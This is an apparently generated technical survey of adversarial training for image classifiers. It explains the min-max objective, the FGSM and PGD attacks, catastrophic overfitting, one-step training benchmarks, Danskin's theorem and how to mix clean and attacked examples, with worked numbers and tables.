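The formula in their paper contains a slip. It multiplies the whole bracket by y, as y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b), which is right only for y = +1. For y = −1, the sign of ε‖w‖₁ flips, so the attack would increase the margin. Huang and colleagues put y in the right place, although their definition of the logistic loss has a stray minus sign.

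Other norms change only how much the attacker can subtract from the margin. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the margin falls by ε times the dual norm of w, which is the largest value of w·v over all v of size at most 1 in the attacker's norm. An ℓ2 attacker moves the input straight against w. An ℓ1 attacker applies the whole perturbation to the coordinate with the largest weight.

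| Attacker's norm | Dual norm of w = (2, −1) | Margin at ε = 0.2 | Margin at ε = 0.3 | Budget that brings the margin to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 norm, 3 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.27 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 norm, 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ norm, 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Once the inner maximum is solved, the defender faces a convex minimisation problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. This makes it possible to work out where training ends up, as Salehi and Hassibi (2020) did in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* for ℓ2 attacks on data that a linear classifier can separate. On such data, ordinary gradient descent is known to approach the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Adversarial training approaches a version that keeps examples with bigger budgets further from the boundary. If every example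 has the same budget, and the budget is smaller than the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, the two boundaries are identical. Ordinary training then already approaches the most robust boundary, so adversarial training has no advantage in the long run. Convergence is extremely slow, though, so the two methods can still differ after any realistic amount of training.

### Why this is not the same as penalising large weights

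The quantity ε‖w‖₁ looks like the ℓ1 penalty that statisticians use to keep weights small. In some regression problems the two are equivalent. Shaham and colleagues list several cases in which minimising the worst-case error over a set of data perturbations is equivalent to minimising the ordinary error plus a penalty on the weights. In classification the two differ, because the ℓ1 penalty is added to the loss, while the attacker's ε‖w‖₁ is subtracted from the margin inside the loss.

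In the example above, the worst perturbation of size 0.2 raises the loss by 0.227. For another input with a margin of 8, the same attack on the same classifier lowers the margin to 7.4 but raises the loss by only 0.0003, since the loss is nearly flat there. An ℓ1 penalty with coefficient 0.2 would add 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 in both cases. This is the most the attacker could add to the loss, because the logistic loss never changes faster than the margin does. The penalty therefore adds the maximum possible increase for every example, even when the attack would barely change the loss.

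Goodfellow and colleagues therefore called the ℓ1 penalty more "worst case" than adversarial training. They also warned that if the classifier fits its data badly, most margins are small or negative, the extra loss doesn't fade, and adversarial training makes the fit worse. With more than two classes, the penalty overestimates the damage further because it allows the attacker a separate perturbation for each output, when a single δ has to serve for all of them. This fits the failure of the weight penalty in their MNIST experiment, where even a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the ε used for adversarial training, left the training error above 5%.

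Huang and colleagues found another way in which adversarial training is weaker than a weight penalty. When a linear classifier can separate the data, the weights in plain logistic regression grow without limit, because larger weights always lower the loss. A penalty stops this growth, but adversarial training is guaranteed to stop it only when the gap between the classes is narrower than twice the attacker's budget, so that the attacker can make examples from the two classes overlap.

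### What a small value guarantees

If the min-max objective has a low value, the classifier's average loss is low whichever perturbations in S an attack uses, even if nobody has invented that attack yet. With cross-entropy as the loss, we can quantify this guarantee for a given value of the objective.

If the classifier gives the correct label a probability above one half, no other label can be more probable, so the prediction is right. This is equivalent to a cross-entropy loss below ln 2, about 0.693. If the loss stays below ln 2 at every allowed point around an input, no allowed attack on that input succeeds. In the linear example, the loss of 0.598 is below this threshold and the loss of 0.744 is above it, which agrees with the signs of the margins.

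To extend this from one input to the whole distribution, count 1 for every input on which some allowed attack succeeds and 0 for every other. Wherever the count is 1, the maximum loss is at least ln 2, so the count is never more than the maximum loss divided by ln 2. Averaging both sides gives

worst-case error ≤ (value of the objective) / ln 2.

A value of 0.1 guarantees a worst-case error of at most 14.4%, and a value of 0.01 guarantees at most 1.4%. The average doesn't show which inputs are vulnerable.

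### Where the guarantee runs out

Once the objective exceeds ln 2, the bound on the worst-case error is above 100% and therefore uninformative. A value of 0.8, for example, gives a bound of 115%. The classifier may still be fairly robust. With ten classes, the correct label can be the top prediction with a probability of only 0.2 if every other label gets less, and the loss is then 1.6. But showing that such a classifier is robust would require a different argument.

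Even when the min-max problem is solved well, its value can be large. The lowest achievable value depends on the classifier's design, because a boundary that avoids the whole ball around each example usually has to be more complicated than one that only separates the examples themselves. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving the same answer to every image, although they could learn to classify clean images. This outcome is consistent with the objective, because a classifier that gives each of ten labels a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 whatever the attacker does, and a small network may not be able to achieve a lower loss.

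The more serious problem is that nobody can compute the maximum for a neural network of realistic size. An attack finds an allowed perturbation, but the loss it produces may be far below the true maximum. The loss measured in training is therefore an underestimate of the objective, and dividing it by ln 2 does not give a reliable upper bound on the error rate under attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255. The network seemed robust when tested with FGSM, with 95.1% accuracy compared with 90.3% on clean images, but its accuracy fell to 0.0% under PGD with the same budget.

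They raised a similar doubt about the experiments of Shaham and colleagues, who had tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. That budget lets an attacker turn any image uniform grey, so the reported accuracy must reflect the weakness of the attack. PGD is stronger, but it too can stop at a local maximum, where every small step lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere in the ball. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) notes that each step of such an attack needs another gradient computation through the whole network, so approximating the maximum more closely takes more computation.

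Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, point out that even finding the extremes of a polynomial over a ball is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every polynomial. They add that adversarial training protects only against the attacks tried during training.

Their alternative replaces the exact maximum with an upper bound that the learner can check. They fit a polynomial Q(x, a), where the extra input a stands for distance, and require Q to increase with a at least as fast as it changes when x moves in any direction. If this holds everywhere, Q(x, r) is at least as large as any value that Q(·, 0) takes within distance r of x, so the learner doesn't need to search for the maximum. A matching argument with −r gives a lower bound. Their algorithm satisfies the condition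 only approximately and smooths the polynomial to compensate. Their proof also assumes Gaussian inputs, and the running time grows very quickly as the boundary becomes more complicated or the permitted error becomes smaller. Lange and colleagues say that robustness for modern large-scale systems is far out of reach.

Even with an exact maximum, the bound limits worst-case error only on the data over which the loss is averaged. If the defender averages over training examples, the error on unseen images may be much higher. This often happens in adversarial training, in a pattern called robust overfitting, where robust accuracy keeps rising on the training set while it falls on the test set.

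### Moving the whole distribution

The same contest has another description, in which the attacker doesn't alter examples one at a time but replaces the distribution they come from. The field that studies it is distributionally robust optimisation. García Trillos and García Trillos (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness and the Use of Wasserstein Ascent-Descent Dynamics*, write it as

min over θ of max over μ̃ of [ R(μ̃, θ) − C(μ, μ̃) ].

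Here μ is the original distribution of inputs and labels, μ̃ is the distribution the attacker replaces it with, and R is the average loss on μ̃. C is the attacker's penalty for the change. Moving an example from one place to another carries a set penalty, and C is the smallest total penalty for rearranging μ into μ̃. Finding this minimum is an optimal transport problem.

The usual objective is the special case in which the penalty for a move is zero if the move stays within ε of the original input and keeps the label, and infinite otherwise. The attacker will then make only moves with zero penalty. Since moving one example doesn't restrict what happens to the others, the attacker's best μ̃ moves each example to the point in its own ball where the loss is highest. The average loss on μ̃ is then the average of the separate maxima, as in the formula of Mądry and colleagues.

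The hard limit on the attacker can be replaced with a finite penalty for moving an input. García Trillos and García Trillos use a constant times the squared distance, so a higher constant means a weaker attack. Suppose the constant is 5 and the classifier is the linear one from before. The attacker moves the input with margin 0.8 by about 0.08 in ℓ2 and an input with margin 8 by less than 0.0001, because moving the second one further would increase the penalty more than the loss. Under a hard ℓ2 budget, the attacker would move both by the full ε. The penalized attack concentrates on examples near the boundary, but training no longer exposes every input to the strongest attack within one fixed radius. García Trillos and García Trillos also let the defender choose a distribution over parameters, which helps them look for Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by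 changing alone.

### Replacing the maximum with a probability of failure

The min-max objective counts an input as a failure if the classifier gets even one point in the ball wrong. Some researchers consider this too strict and ask how likely a random perturbation is to cause an error. Webb and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind in 2018. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the classifier classifies the input correctly when the perturbation is drawn from a stated distribution, such as Gaussian noise.

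The linear example shows how much the two measures can differ. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the classifier is not robust, since the perturbation (−0.3, +0.3) brings its margin to −0.1. But the failures fill only a small triangle in one corner of the square of allowed perturbations. An attacker who knows w can always choose a perturbation in that triangle, but if both coordinates are drawn uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3, the classifier fails only 0.7% of the time, so its probabilistic robustness is 99.3%.

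Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, build a training method on this measure. They prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness by the same step as in the ln 2 bound. Every misclassified point has at least a certain loss, so a small expected loss leaves room for only a small probability of failure. With cross-entropy, that minimum loss is at least ln 2, which gives

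probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − (expected loss under the noise) / ln 2.

The expected loss replaces the maximum. In the linear example, this loss is about 0.387, which gives a valid but very loose lower bound of 44%, compared with the true figure of 99.3%.

To raise the bound, Zhang and colleagues generate perturbed inputs with a random process that favours closeness to the original and high loss. They weight each input by exp(−c × loss), where c is a positive constant, and scale the weights to sum to 1. With c = 1, two perturbed inputs with losses of 0.5 and 2.5 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. A strict maximum would put all the weight on the second input, which has the higher loss. Zhang and colleagues report that the method consistently improves probabilistic robustness, and that adding the same weights to PGD training can also improve it.

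The random process produces damaging perturbations more often than plain noise would, and the weights correct for this. With enough samples, the weighted loss approaches the average loss under Gaussian noise. The method then amounts to training on random noise, which did almost nothing against FGSM in the 2014 MNIST experiment. With a limited number of samples, the correction is incomplete and training still emphasizes the damaging perturbations, which may explain some of the benefit. High probabilistic robustness is useful against sensor noise or other accidents, but it gives little assurance against an attacker who can follow the gradient.

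## How the training loop attacks and updates the classifier

No practical method computes the exact inner maximum for a large neural network, so the training loop runs an attack and treats the perturbation it finds as if it were the worst one. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, sets out the loop roughly as follows, starting from some initial parameters θ:

1. Draw a random batch of K training examples.
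2. For each example (x, y), keep θ fixed and run an attack to find a δ in S that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) large.
3. Keep each δ fixed and compute the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ.
4. Average the K gradients, move θ a short step in the opposite direction, and start again with a new batch.

Apart from the attack, the training loop is ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The update treats the perturbation δ as a constant, even though δ depends on the classifier's parameters θ.

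A multi-step attack takes up most of the computation in adversarial training. Each gradient takes a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to differentiate it. Ordinary training needs one such pair per batch, and an attack with k steps needs k more. Training against a one-step attack therefore takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and training against a seven-step attack takes about eight times as much.

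The attack doesn't have to start when training does. Kurakin and colleagues trained their ImageNet network on clean images alone for the first 10,000 of about 150,000 iterations, so that they could reuse one partly trained network in many experiments. Longer delays barely changed accuracy on clean images but lowered it on strongly perturbed images by up to 4%.

### FGSM solves a simplified problem

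FGSM replaces the loss near x with a straight-line approximation and finds the worst perturbation for that. Let vᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to the i-th number in the image. For a small δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σ vᵢδᵢ.

The attacker can't change the first term, and the second is a weighted sum like that of a linear unit, with the slopes as weights. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best choice is therefore again to set each δᵢ to ε times the sign of vᵢ, which gives the FGSM formula,

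x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where ∇ₓL is the list of all the slopes. If the slopes are 0.5 and −0.1 and ε is 0.1, FGSM raises the first number by 0.1, lowers the second by 0.1, and predicts that the loss will rise by 0.06. A steep slope and a shallow one produce the same size of change, because each number has its own separate limit.

For logistic regression, this perturbation is exactly the worst one. In a neural network, the slopes can change inside the ball, so a full-length step may overshoot. Suppose the loss changes by δ − 10δ² when one pixel moves by δ. The slope at the original image is 1, so with a budget of 0.2, FGSM raises the pixel by 0.2. The linear approximation gives a rise of 0.2 in the loss, but the loss falls by 0.2. The loss is highest at δ = 0.05, which an attack taking smaller steps could find.

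### PGD takes many small steps

PGD starts at a random point in the ball, computes the slopes there, moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back into the ball. It then computes new slopes at the new image and repeats. Written as a formula, with xᵗ for the image after t steps and Π for projection, this is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

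The formula in Mądry and colleagues' paper has the gradient at x rather than at xᵗ. If it were followed literally, every step would go in the same direction, and the attack would end at or near the point that FGSM reaches in one step. This is almost certainly a slip, because such an attack couldn't have produced the large gaps between FGSM and PGD in their results. Kurakin and colleagues had already written an earlier version of the attack, without the random start, with the gradient at the current image. Cevher points out that "ascent" would be more accurate than "descent" in the attack's name, since the attack increases the loss.

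For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2, on the 0 to 255 scale. The attack can therefore move a pixel value of 100 in the original image anywhere from 92 to 108, and the random start might first raise it to 105.

| Step | Direction that raises the loss | Value after the step | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 105 |
| 1 | Up | 107 | 107 |
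| 2 | Up | 109 | 108 |
| 3 | Down | 106 | 106 |
| 4 | Down | 104 | 104 |

The direction can reverse at the third step because the rest of the image has changed too, so brightening this pixel may no longer raise the loss. If the direction reverses and then stays the same, the last three steps lower the pixel to 98. If the slope at the original image were positive, FGSM would set this pixel to 108 and stop.

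The seven steps add up to 14, so a pixel can cross most of its range of 16 in one attack. During training, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from only one starting point per image. They saw no benefit in using more, because the loop returns to each image many times and draws a new starting point each time.

### The experiments of 2017

Mądry and colleagues couldn't compute the maximum loss in the ball, so they looked for other evidence that PGD was good enough at approximating it. They took five test images and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random points in the ball until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image were very similar, with no outliers, even though the runs ended at different points. The final perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the ball and nearly at right angles to one another.

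Madry et al. conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD should also resist other such attacks. They acknowledged that their experiment couldn't rule out an isolated peak in the loss that every PGD run had missed.

Their MNIST results also show that extra restarts can strengthen an attack even when they reach similar losses. They trained a network with two convolutional layers against PGD with 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. It classified 98.8% of clean test images correctly, and 93.2% under the same attack. With 20 starting points per image, accuracy fell to 90.4%, and increasing the steps to 100 as well lowered it to 89.3%, the lowest figure in the study for this network. If an image is near the decision boundary, a slightly higher loss can be enough to get it misclassified.

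This network was small enough to inspect, and its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. These filters in effect compared each pixel with a threshold, which removes small changes to dark pixels. When the researchers built such features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

Larger networks had lower loss under attack. The group started with an MNIST network with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, then repeatedly doubled its size. The small networks collapsed to predicting one class under PGD training.

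On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times wider.

| Network | Trained on | Clean | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
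| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

*Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set with a budget of 8/255.*

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its clean accuracy by about eight points. For PGD-trained networks, the extra width raised clean accuracy by nearly eight points but robust accuracy by only about two. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory", and concluded that robust networks might nevertheless be within reach. That hope was reasonable in 2017, given how little earlier defences had achieved against strong attacks.

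### How a weak attack produces a false score

The FGSM-trained wide network would look like the best in the table if FGSM were the only test, but under PGD it did slightly worse than the network with no defence. The cause is again gradient masking. FGSM tests only the corner of the ball that the gradient at the original image points to, so the network can lower its training loss by turning that gradient towards a harmless corner.

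The FGSM-trained networks also did better on attacked images than on clean ones, which should have been a warning, because an attack is supposed to make images harder to classify. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same thing on ImageNet and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation it adds to the image depends on that label. If the perturbation is simple and predictable enough, the network can learn to recognize it and work out the label from it instead of from the picture.

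"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" counted a label as leaked when the network correctly classified an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassified one made from the same image without that label. The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label, and also with many-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. The paper also found up to 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images in the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained in 2014. Nobody had noticed because attacked images still produced more errors than clean ones overall.

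Kurakin and colleagues recommended replacing the true label in a one-step attack with the label to which the network assigns the highest probability. In their main training runs, they instead used an attack that takes one step towards the label with the lowest probability. This prevents label leaking but doesn't make the attack strong. The resulting network's accuracy fell to 1.5% under a many-step attack, so label leaking can't be the whole reason one-step training fails.

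### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained with FGSM, a one-step attack, can become fairly robust to PGD over many epochs (passes through the training data) and then lose nearly all of that robustness within one more epoch. This sudden loss is called catastrophic overfitting, whereas robust overfitting is gradual.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a small residual network, trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, whose accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan repeated the run, saving the parameters much more often, and found that most of the fall took place within 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, robust accuracy dropped from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

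Pan also measured the cosine of the angle between the direction of the training attack and the direction found by PGD. The cosine is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are unrelated, and it fell from 0.82 to 0.00 between the same two checkpoints. FGSM was no longer finding harmful perturbations, so the network was in effect training on easy, nearly clean images. This explains why clean accuracy went up and why the training loss didn't reveal the problem. Testing with a three-step attack was also misleading, because accuracy under it rose to 86% as accuracy under the ten-step attack collapsed.

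*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, shortly before the collapse, FGSM starts to lower the loss on a few training images, as in the example of the pixel that overshoots. Its proposed remedy penalises changes in the network's behaviour on these abnormal examples. In Pan's runs, the two attack directions diverged over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy fell, too quickly for a check once per epoch to catch reliably. The first images to lose robustness tended to be those the network had classified by the smallest margin.

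Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data and the network learns to respond to it. The perturbation would correspond to the planted pattern, much as it does in label leaking. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the network almost completely forgets the features that several classes share. These accounts are compatible, since a network that relies on the attack's pattern needs other features less.

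Pan instead asks why training doesn't undo the damage. Many training programs keep a running average of the parameters, which changes much more slowly than the parameters do. The average stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed parameters changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy. Because the loss is nearly flat along this line, gradient descent does little to move the parameters back toward the average.

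### Cheaper training and its repairs

Researchers accept these risks because PGD training is slow. Two proposals from 2019 and 2020 made one-step training a serious alternative.

Shafahi and colleagues (2019) introduced "free" adversarial training, which computes the gradients for the parameters and the pixels in a single backward pass. It uses the first to update θ and the second to update δ, and replays each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up. If the loop replays each batch four times but makes a quarter as many passes through the data, it takes about as much computation as ordinary training. However, each perturbation is slightly out of date, because it comes from a gradient computed before the latest change to θ.

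Wong and colleagues (2020) returned to FGSM but started it from a random point in the ball. This "fast" training takes almost the same amount of compute as plain FGSM training and often avoids catastrophic overfitting. Later methods try to make it more reliable, and *SORA* (2026) sorts them by their main strategy. Some use more randomness. N-FGSM, for example, draws its starting noise from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result back into the ball. Others change the step size during training, and one method from 2025 sets it separately for each image, based on how similar the random noise is to the gradient direction.

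Other repairs add a penalty to the loss. GradAlign penalises differences between the network's gradients at neighbouring points, which makes the straight-line approximation that FGSM uses more accurate. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

These methods are hard to compare across papers because groups use different networks, training schedules and extra data. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods, using each to train the same kind of network for 100 epochs with no extra data. The following results are for CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

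| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 |
| Fast (FGSM with random start) | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 2,937 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 |
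| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 |

N-FGSM has the best trade-off between training time and robustness in the table. It takes no longer than plain FGSM and is within three points of the most robust method. LIET, which limits the label information available during training, and NuAT come within half a point of the most robust method in about 40% of its training time. GradAlign is almost as slow as PGD and has little advantage over N-FGSM.

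Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or beat PGD training. On CIFAR-10, one-step methods beat plain PGD by up to six points, but PGD training that averages the parameters over time slightly beats every one-step method in the table. Averaging adds only about 1% to the training time, so there is little reason to leave it out.

Most of the collapses also don't show up in the table, because for every method Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on a held-out set of 1,000 images. If a run collapsed halfway, its score comes from before the collapse, which is why plain FGSM training gets 37.3% rather than nearly zero. This is a sensible way to choose a network, but it requires monitoring the training with a strong attack. Even with this selection, the results for fast training had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs,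 compared with 0.4 for N-FGSM.

Pan's later method trains with a loss that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images, both image by image and across the batch. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on the held-out images and, if it has fallen too far below its best value, resets the parameters to their running average. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none of the four runs with it did. Those four averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, practically the same as PGD with weight averaging. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method reached 27.15%, a quarter of a percentage point above the many-step method it was compared with, using roughly half the computation.

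These are the best results Pan knows of for fast training, though they beat earlier fast methods by about half a point or less on both datasets. The reset doesn't prevent catastrophic overfitting on its own. In plain FGSM training, the running average eventually drifts as well, so the reset needs the extra penalties to keep the average robust.

### Danskin's theorem and the update

The loop computes the loss gradient at one perturbation and moves θ against it, but the aim is to lower the maximum loss over all perturbations. Even if the attack is strong, the attacker may respond to the new θ with a different δ, so it isn't obvious that the maximum will fall.

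Mądry and colleagues justified the update with a theorem that Danskin published in 1966. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one example and φ(θ) the maximum of g over all δ in S. The theorem requires S to be compact, which any closed norm ball is. It also requires g to be differentiable in θ for every δ, with a gradient that changes continuously in both θ and δ. Under these conditions, if θ moves in a direction h, the initial rate of change of φ is

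max over δ* of h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ*),

where δ* ranges over all the perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one such perturbation, φ is differentiable at θ, and its gradient is simply the gradient of g at that perturbation. The standard update is then correct. As long as this gradient isn't zero, a small enough step against it lowers the worst-case loss.

Real networks don't meet all of these conditions. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the loss has kinks where it isn't differentiable. Mądry and colleagues argued that training would practically never land exactly on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks but still needs a perturbation that attains the maximum. If the attack returns a weaker perturbation, the computed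 gradient can be zero, which stops training even though θ could still improve.

PGD usually finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues replied that Danskin's theorem can be applied to a smaller region in which that local maximum is the highest point. This shows only that the update lowers the worst loss in that region, and the loss may rise elsewhere in the ball. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) instead measures how close the attack is to finished, using a linear approximation of the loss at the current image to estimate the largest further increase within the ball. If this estimate is small and the loss meets some further assumptions, training has a convergence guarantee even with approximate maxima.

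A different problem arises when several perturbations tie for the maximum, because moving against the gradient at one of them can then raise the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues claimed in a corollary that such a move lowers the loss whenever the gradient isn't zero. They showed that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and inferred that moving against it must lower it. This inference holds for smooth functions, but the worst-case loss is a maximum over perturbations, so it can have a sharp corner from which it rises in both directions.

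A made-up loss with two parameters shows what can go wrong. Let

g = 10δθ₁ + θ₂,

with δ between −1 and 1. The attacker picks the sign of δ to match θ₁, so the worst-case loss is 10|θ₁| + θ₂. Start at θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 5, where the worst-case loss is 5 and every δ ties for the maximum. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1. The gradient there is (10, 1), and a step of 0.01 against it leads to θ₁ = −0.1 and θ₂ = 4.99. The attacker switches to δ = −1, and the worst-case loss rises to 5.99.

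A smaller step in the same direction doesn't help, because a step of size η always raises the worst-case loss by 99η. A better step would have lowered θ₂ alone by 0.01, reducing the loss to 4.99. The gradient at δ = 1 isn't enough to find this direction, but the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 average to (0, 1), and a step against that average lowers only θ₂.

In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues identified the error and gave a counterexample to the corollary. They also proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several adversarial examples for each update. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), DDi searches for the weighted combination of these examples' gradients that best approximates the steepest descent direction.

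Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near ties cause almost the same problem. If θ₁ were 0.001 in the example, δ = 1 would be the only maximum and the theorem would apply, but any step larger than about 0.0002 would still raise the worst-case loss. Near ties also seem to be common. The many PGD runs of 2017 ended at very different perturbations with similar losses. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* shows the same pattern and states that the best perturbation is typically not unique.

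The error has mattered less in practice than one might expect. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi was more stable than PGD training and made networks robust faster early on. But these networks had smooth units and no batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network using the statistics of each batch. PGD training still did better with ReLU units and batch normalization, which most image classifiers of this kind use. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain this, and Cevher, a co-author, remarks that the lack of a guaranteed descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

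The two-parameter example suggests one possible reason. After the bad step, θ₁ is −0.1 and δ = −1 is the only maximum, with gradient (−10, 1). The next update, with step size 0.01, brings θ₁ back to 0 and lowers θ₂ to 4.98. The worst-case loss has gone from 5 to 5.99 to 4.98, the same value that two steps in the right direction would have reached. Training can therefore make progress even if a single update raises the worst-case loss, as long as the attack finds the new worst perturbation each time. This recovery isn't guaranteed for a neural network, whose loss, unlike the example's, isn't convex.

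## How to mix clean and adversarial examples

The min-max objective includes only the loss on attacked inputs, but most inputs a classifier receives in use are clean. Defenders therefore have to decide whether to keep clean images in the training data and how much weight to give them.

### The recipes

Goodfellow and colleagues used every image twice, once clean and once attacked. With J for the loss and x′ for the FGSM version of x, they minimised

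αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x′, y).

In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", Goodfellow et al. set α, the weight on the clean loss, to 0.5 in all their experiments. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they didn't try other values.

Kurakin and colleagues used each image only once per batch. From a batch of m images, they replaced k with attacked versions and computed

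(sum of clean losses + λ × sum of attacked losses) / ((m − k) + λk).

k is the number of attacked images in each batch, and λ is the weight of each attacked image relative to a clean one. In the experiments, each batch had 32 images, 16 of them attacked, and λ was 0.3. The clean images then have a total weight of 16 and the attacked images 4.8, so the attacked half of the batch gets 4.8/20.8, or about 23%, of the weight.

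Huang and colleagues, and later Mądry and colleagues, left clean images out of training, which amounts to setting α to zero. On MNIST, Huang's group found that this beat Goodfellow's mixture by about six points under attack.

A weighted mixture is still a min-max problem. The clean term doesn't contain δ, so it can be moved inside the maximum:

αL(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) max L(θ, x + δ, y) = max [ αL(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

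where both maxima are over δ in S. The attacker can't affect the clean term, and multiplying the other term by a positive number doesn't change which δ is worst. The attacker therefore has the same best perturbation for every α below 1.

The weight does change which classifier the defender should choose. In the min-max example, one classifier had average losses of 0.05 on clean inputs and 3.0 under attack, and the other had 0.3 and 0.6. At α = 0.5, the mixed loss is 1.53 for the first and 0.45 for the second. The first, less robust classifier has the lower mixed loss only when α is above about 0.91.

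Mixing also weakens the guarantee that a low value gives. If the mixed objective has value V, the worst-case loss can be as high as V/(1 − α), because the clean loss might be zero. The worst-case error is then at most V/((1 − α) ln 2). For V = 0.1 and α = 0.5, this bound is 28.9%, compared with 14.4% when all the weight is on attacked inputs.

### How many images to attack

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with their recipe. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%, and accuracy under a one-step attack with a budget of 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%. Many-step attacks still succeeded. In a deeper version of the network, clean accuracy fell slightly less, from 78.7% to 78.1%.

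On MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that it acts as a regulariser, making the training data harder to fit. This helps when a network has few examples and would otherwise overfit. Networks trained on ImageNet still make many errors on their training images, so making those images harder to fit can reduce clean accuracy.

The group also varied the number of attacked images per batch. They trained and tested with a one-step attack towards the least likely label, which avoids label leaking.

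| Attacked images out of 32 | Share of the weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 75.8% |

*Test budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. The shares assume that λ was 0.3 in every run.*

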